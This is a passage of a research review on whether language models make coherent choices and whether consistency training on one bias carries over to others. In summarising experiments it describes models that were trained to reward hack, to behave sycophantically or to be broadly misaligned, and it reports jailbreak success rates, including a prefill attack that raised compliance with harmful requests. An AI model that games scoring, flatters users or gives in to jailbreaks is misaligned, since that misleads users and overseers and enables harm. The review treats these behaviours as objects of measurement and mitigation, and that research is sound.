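How researchers measure variation can also determine whether larger models look more or less coherent. Hägele and colleagues (2026) report that the share of a model's error due to noise grows as models become larger and reason for longer. Graham and colleagues object that this share can rise because a model improves. When they ran the original code, a model that gave the correct answer eight times out of nine scored 1, meaning completely incoherent, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. When they instead measured how often repeated answers disagreed, the largest model in each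 of three families was more consistent than the smallest.

### Evidence from the same models

Testing whether framing effects and axiom violations occur together requires measuring both in the same models. Wasson and colleagues' study of moral choices comes close, because it presented every pair of situations in both orders, and order should not affect which situation is worse. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, reversing the order changed either the ranking or which choices broke transitivity. In eight, it changed whether the choices were weakly transitive.

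| Model | Sets that fit one ranking at 90% (of 12) | Sets that fit a mixture (of 12) | Severity levels unaffected by order (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 did best on both weak transitivity (ten of its 12 sets) and stability, and DeepSeek came second on both (nine sets were weakly transitive). So the failures tended to occur in the same models, though five models are too few to estimate how closely the failures are related. Preference strength could explain much of this pattern. If a model picks one situation 95% of the time, a small order effect will not reverse its choice, and random fluctuations are unlikely to create a cycle. If it is near 50% on most pairs, both can easily happen.

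In the same data, Grok's choices at one severity level were coherent within each frame but not between them. The choices were weakly transitive in both orders. In the original order, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation. With the pairs reversed, it ranked physical harm second least bad, and the rest of the ranking was nearly reversed too. Position bias alone can produce this pattern. If the original prompts always list the seven principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first option will have a perfectly transitive ranking, and the reversed prompts will give exactly the opposite one. That model would appear coherent in a transitivity test that used only one order.

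Buchanan and Foster also measured both kinds of failure and concluded that models with a strong preference for one letter are more sensitive to irrelevant alternatives. But across the twelve models in their table, the rank correlation between the two scores is only about 0.4, which could easily arise by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had one of the strongest letter preferences but was among the least affected by an irrelevant third option, while Gemma 2 9B was nearly the reverse.

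Both scores also depend on the size of a model's logits, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities. Buchanan and Foster estimate that one extra percentage point of expected return changes the logit by 1.48 in Gemma 4 and by 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. A disturbance worth the same number of points of return would therefore give Gemma 4 a far worse score. Among the seven open-weight models, the order by logit scale is almost exactly the reverse of the order by sensitivity score. A rough conversion of the average scores suggests that the irrelevant option shifted Gemma 4's comparison by the equivalent of about 1.8 points of return and Llama's by about 4, even though Gemma 4 had the worst score of the twelve models and Llama the best.

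Song and colleagues' results suggest a weaker link. They note that small changes in how they displayed a gamble could produce very different answers, although violations of transitivity within a display were rare. Comparing separate studies suggests the same. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 1.000 for transitivity on Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, yet their sensitivity to framing differed widely in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, where the frame changed GPT-4o mini's advice in 63.3% of cases and Claude's in 22.8%. Transitive choices in one setting evidently do not prevent framing effects in another.

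Such comparisons can show that models sometimes have one property without the other, but not how strongly the two are associated. The models chose portfolios by giving a single letter without reasoning, whereas they explained their advice. A model might also be less transitive on medical decisions than on portfolios.

None of these studies tested both gain-loss framing and the independence axiom on the same gambles, which is the comparison that matters most for the Allais pattern. A researcher could do this without much difficulty by offering the $30 and $45 gambles at full and reduced probabilities, describing each as a gain and as a loss from a larger starting sum, and sampling every version many times in both orders. With enough models, the researcher could then check whether those with larger framing effects also violate independence more often, after adjusting for how close each model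 is to indifference.

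## Does training one kind of consistency improve others?

Even if framing effects and axiom violations tended to occur in the same models, training away one might leave the other in place. The most direct test would be to train a model for framing invariance and then check whether its choices between lotteries satisfy the axioms. A limited search found no such experiment. But researchers have measured how consistency training affects behaviour it did not target, and the gains mostly shrink or become erratic as the tests differ more from the training data.

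### Cues missing from the training data

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to ignore one kind of cue, a user's suggested answer, and then tested it on eight other biases. The figures below are biased reasoning rates, except those for "Are you sure?" and option order, which show how often the model changed its answer. The control is the model fine-tuned on its own clean responses without any cues.

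| Source of bias | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggested answer (the trained cue) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Same question shown earlier with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Black square that marked the right answer in the examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost | 34% | 33% | 25% |
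| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT lowered the average by 16 points. The control lowered it by 5, so the pairing of clean and wrapped prompts accounts for about 11 of those points. BCT removed 86% of the bias from the trained cue but only 37% from the other cues.

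The reductions varied widely, and Chua and colleagues see no obvious pattern in them. A cue's similarity to the trained cue predicts its reduction poorly. An answer inserted as the model's own names an option outright, much as a user's suggestion does, but its effect fell by only about a quarter, while the effect of the black square, which doesn't name an option, fell by more than half. Arguments may have been hard to resist because the model copied their flawed steps, whereas most other cues only drew it towards an option.

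Training on varied wordings of the suggestion reduced the untrained biases by an average of 37%, compared with 20% when training used a single wording.

The betting test comes closest to a decision under risk. BCT made the model less likely to judge a bet by its result instead of its expected value, even though the only cue used in training was a user's opinion. This is weak evidence that learning to ignore a cue can improve reasoning about gambles, but it is not evidence that the model's own choices became more coherent.

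Later experiments found both wider and narrower transfer. A series of harmless facts about a historical figure can lead a model to adopt that person's identity. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* applied BCT to 200 prompts containing facts about Hitler. The trained model stopped adopting any of the 44 identities tested, 43 of which were not in the training data. But none of the paper's methods worked on a sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic, though they reduced sycophancy on other tests.

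### Paraphrases and the order of options

Training GPT-3.5 with BCT to ignore a user's opinion did not make its answers more consistent when questions were reworded. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, checked that the right answers stayed the same, and measured the entropy of the model's answers, which is one bit for an even split between two options. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control training. GPT-4's entropy was 0.76 bits, so a lower value was possible on these paraphrases.

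Training directly on paraphrases can make answers to new questions more consistent too. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained systems that look up documents before answering, rewarding them for giving similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. The systems were also more consistent on a dataset they had not trained on. Consistency across languages seems to carry over less well. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), training on factual prompts in several languages brought little useful improvement on multiple-choice questions.

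BCT affected option-order bias the least, probably because swapping the options adds no text for the model to ignore, and every version of the question must list them in some order. After training, a swap still changed the model's answer about as often as if it had flipped a coin each time.

This matters for the axioms because researchers usually test transitivity with pairs of options. Suppose a model has a transitive ranking, A over B over C, but position decides its answer on 49% of pairs. If each pair appears once in a random order, an answer agrees with the ranking with probability $0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755$. The three answers form a cycle with probability

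$$0.755^2 \times 0.245 + 0.245^2 \times 0.755 \approx 0.185.$$

The first term covers the cycle in which the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The second covers the reverse cycle. Random answers would form a cycle 25% of the time. A model that had learned to ignore every user suggestion could still have a cycle rate closer to 25% than to zero.

Removing the effect of order would not remove every cycle in a model's preferences. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies models that compare the quality of responses, and attributes their cycles partly to position bias and partly to intransitivity in the models' reasoning.

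### Training against one threat and testing on another

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* also tested whether training against one threat protects against others. It used three versions of Gemma 3 27B, each trained against a single threat and tested on four. In the table, sycophancy is the rate of biased reasoning as a share of the untrained model's rate. Frustration is another model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how distressed the responses sound when a user keeps rejecting them. The last column shows how much more often the model complied with harmful requests when an attacker wrote the start of its response. Lower is better throughout.

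| Training | Sycophancy | Successful jailbreaks | Frustration | Extra compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| MLPCT against sycophancy | 4% | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| BCT against jailbreaks | 42% | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| BCT against frustration | 94% | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training against frustration made jailbreaks far more successful. The target responses stayed calm and kept engaging with a difficult user, which is the wrong way to respond to a dangerous request. The paper concludes that transfer helps when two threats call for the same correction and can backfire when they call for opposite ones. The model apparently learned a way of responding rather than a general rule about which parts of a prompt to ignore, since such a rule should not have made it more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

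Training against jailbreaks reduced sycophancy by more than half and nearly eliminated frustration. The paper suggests that the model learned to refuse more reliably when a confident prompt pushed it towards the wrong behaviour. But jailbreak results did not improve, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Some of the drop in sycophancy may come from training on the model's own responses, because Chua and colleagues' control lowered sycophancy by 28% without any cues. The comparison between threats has no such control.

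Gautam, Shah and colleagues say in their summary of the paper that they cherry-picked the strongest interventions for this comparison. The comparison also uses only one model. The results show that both kinds of transfer can happen, but not how often to expect either.

### Training on comparisons between options

Liu, Guo and colleagues (*Aligning with Logic*, 2024) trained a model on sets of mutually consistent comparisons. They first asked existing models to compare pairs of items, such as two summaries of the same article, and measured three properties of their answers.

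- Transitivity is the share of randomly sampled groups of items whose comparisons contain no cycle. With $M$ groups $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of $K$ items each, the score is $s_{\text{tran}}(K) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[S_i \text{ has no cycle}]$. The paper uses five items. Random answers would score about 12%, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of ten answers form a ranking.
- Order independence, which the paper calls commutativity, is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same item after the two swap places.
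- Negation consistency is the share of comparisons in which asking the opposite question, such as which summary is less coherent, produces the opposite answer.

Order independence is a form of description invariance. Negation consistency is closer to procedure invariance, because picking the better item and picking the worse one are two ways to elicit the same ranking.

A model could score well on one property and badly on the others. When comparing summaries, Mistral-7B scored 95.1% for transitivity, 59.9% for order independence and 51.2% for negation consistency. Step-by-step reasoning often made transitivity worse. For example, it lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 91.0% to 65.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model applied different standards in different comparisons. Tak and colleagues, however, found that reasoning improved compliance with the axioms, perhaps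 because a model can judge every gamble by its expected payout.

For training, Liu and colleagues used people's comparisons of summaries and reversed 10% of the labels to simulate noise. They then repaired the data by ranking the summaries by their wins minus losses, divided by their number of comparisons.

Suppose the labels favour A over B twice, B over C once and C over A once. The scores are 1/3 for A, 0 for C and −1/3 for B, so the repaired ranking is A, C, B. This ranking removes the cycle but contradicts two of the four labels, B over C and C over A. Making the data coherent can therefore discard some of the evidence in it.

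The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on the noisy comparisons, on the repaired ones, and on the repaired ones plus negated versions. The table shows results on 200 test examples.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Order independence | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
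| Repaired and negated comparisons | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the gain in transitivity came from learning the task on noisy data, which raised the score by 10.8 points. Repairing the data added another 3.5 points, but removing contradictions might not account for all of that, because the repair also doubled the number of comparisons.

Liu and colleagues found that negation consistency improved only when they trained on negated questions. Adding these questions slightly lowered the other scores. The researchers attribute this to distraction and forgetting, but differences of less than a point could be noise in a test this small.

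The experiment in the last row of the table is the closest available substitute for the missing one. Training the model to give consistent answers across two ways of asking raised agreement between them by 27 points but did not improve transitivity. However, transitivity was already above 95%, so there was little room for improvement. The data also contained correct labels and explicit rankings, which ordinary consistency training does not have.

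Yu, Liu and colleagues (*ELSPR*, 2025) removed contradictory comparisons from the training data instead of adding new comparisons. They had Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, judge pairs of responses to open-ended questions, and used its judgements to train the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Where the judgements formed cycles, the researchers ranked the responses involved by number of wins and dropped the judgements that disagreed with the ranking, which removed about 20% of the data.

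Before training, an average of 82% of the small model's responses were part of a cycle in its judgements. This fell to 60% after training on either all the data or a random four-fifths of it, and to 47% when the contradictory judgements were removed from the training data. The teacher's share was 68%, so the small model ended up more transitive than its teacher. When the researchers also tested each model on the kinds of questions it had not trained on, filtering out contradictory judgements still reduced the share from 64.3% to 50.5%.

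Some of this improvement may come from the judge becoming less sensitive to the order of the responses. If a judge changed its answer when two responses swapped places, Yu and colleagues recorded a tie. When A beats B and B beats C, a tie between A and C counts as completing a cycle. The filter also dropped at least one of the two answers when they conflicted across orders, so it discouraged order effects as well as true cycles. Greater invariance to order would then have directly improved measured transitivity, but the paper does not separate this effect from a reduction in true cycles.

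### Penalties for violating the axioms

A limited search for training aimed at independence or other lottery axioms found only a proposal. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes three versions of a method that gives a model many synthetic choices and penalises it in proportion to how far its answers are from any coherent set of beliefs and preferences. The method needs no labels, because the penalty depends only on how the answers fit together.

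1. For probabilities, the penalty is the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. If it gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, a bettor who stakes 50 cents against each makes 10 cents whatever the weather.
2. For purchases at different prices, the penalty depends on how much the budgets would have to shrink before the choices stopped contradicting each other. It detects cycles, so it covers transitivity.
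3. For choices under uncertainty, the penalty measures how far the choices are from maximising expected utility with one set of beliefs and one risk-averse utility function.

An agent can pass the second test and fail the third. Suppose a model can buy rain tickets, which pay $1 if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay $1 if it stays dry. With $8 to spend, it buys 10 rain tickets at 60 cents and 5 dry tickets at 40 cents. With $48 to spend and the prices reversed, it buys 30 rain tickets and 60 dry tickets.

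There is no cycle, because the model could not have afforded the second set of tickets the first time. But a risk-averse agent that maximises expected utility would buy more of the expensive ticket only if it thought the outcome that ticket pays on was likely enough. The first purchase implies a chance of rain of at least 60% and the second a chance of at most 40%, so no single belief is consistent with both. According to Andrews, researchers do not appear to have run this kind of test on language models.

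Andrews would describe each problem in several ways and penalise any contradictions between the answers, so the same training could also target framing effects, though it would miss some. If a model buys one basket under one wording and a different basket of equal cost under another, the purchase test counts the model as indifferent between them. The penalty then stays at zero unless the model's other choices rule out indifference. A developer who wanted invariance would also need a penalty term that compares the answers directly.

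Andrews runs no experiments, but he cites several showing that training can improve the coherence of a model's probabilities. One suggests that training for accuracy can also improve coherence. Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward accurate forecasts, and the model's forecasts also contradicted each other less often.

### Behaviour that training makes more common

The effects of consistency training also depend on how the model already behaves. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani applied seven methods to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave in one of four ways.

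- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by writing code that works only on the test cases.
- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that a model picks up from narrow training data, here including risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation means relying on a misleading pattern, such as a link between restaurant ratings and mentions of ambience.
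- Sycophancy meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

Two of the seven methods were BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model generated its own training examples, for instance by choosing the most confident of three responses or by revising a draft. The table shows how often each behaviour became less common, with the average change in percentage points in brackets.

| Behaviour | All methods | ACT | BCT |
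|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of runs | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

In Africa and Mani's experiments, sycophancy usually increased, the opposite of what Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues found. Africa and Mani explain that the earlier models mostly gave good answers to clean prompts, while their own models were already sycophantic on clean prompts. This explanation fits the BCT loss, which is minimized by copying whatever the model does on clean prompts. It is less clear how the explanation applies to the paper's own example, where the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion to agree with.

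Africa and Mani propose that consistency training reinforces behaviour that persists across samples and prompts, and weakens behaviour that varies. A sycophantic model praises and agrees with the user in much the same way each time, whereas reward hacks differ from task to task. To support this, they compared how an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model responded to the same prompts, and found that the responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it measures variation between two models, while the proposal is about variation within one.

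They also derived a condition for methods that sample several responses and train on the one with the highest score. These methods make misbehaviour more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to be bad. For example, if half of a model's responses are sycophantic and always outscore the others, the best of three will be sycophantic $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ of the time. If they always score lower, it will be sycophantic only 12.5% of the time.

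In the experiments, however, the score usually predicted only weakly whether a response was bad, and training on a single response reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several. Africa and Mani conclude that the reduction comes mainly from a broader change in the training text, not from choosing among responses.

A control that trained on one response per prompt, with no selection, supports this for two of the behaviours. It reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, although the second reduction averaged only 0.8 points. Sycophancy did not increase in the control, so Africa and Mani attribute its increase elsewhere to selection and revision. This attribution is in some tension with the weak link between scores and misbehaviour. The control is also not entirely neutral, because it always took the most likely next token, which can make common behaviour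 more common even without choosing between responses.

Several things limit how far the findings apply to deployed models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama but barely changed in the version trained to follow instructions. In exploratory runs on 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased instead of falling. The researchers also induced all the misbehaviour artificially, and naturally occurring versions might be more or less stable. Even so, the side effects extended beyond the four behaviours. Scores on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113.

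Africa and Mani did not study choices between options, but their account can be used to predict how training would affect them. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. Its three answers form a cycle in 28% of cases, and training it on its most common answers would push that rate towards 100%. If the model instead picked A over C 60% of the time, its answers would form a cycle in 24% of cases, and the same training would push the rate towards zero. The two models would be hard to tell apart from a few samples, so a developer would have to repeat each question many times before training to know whether training was likely to remove the cycles or make them permanent.
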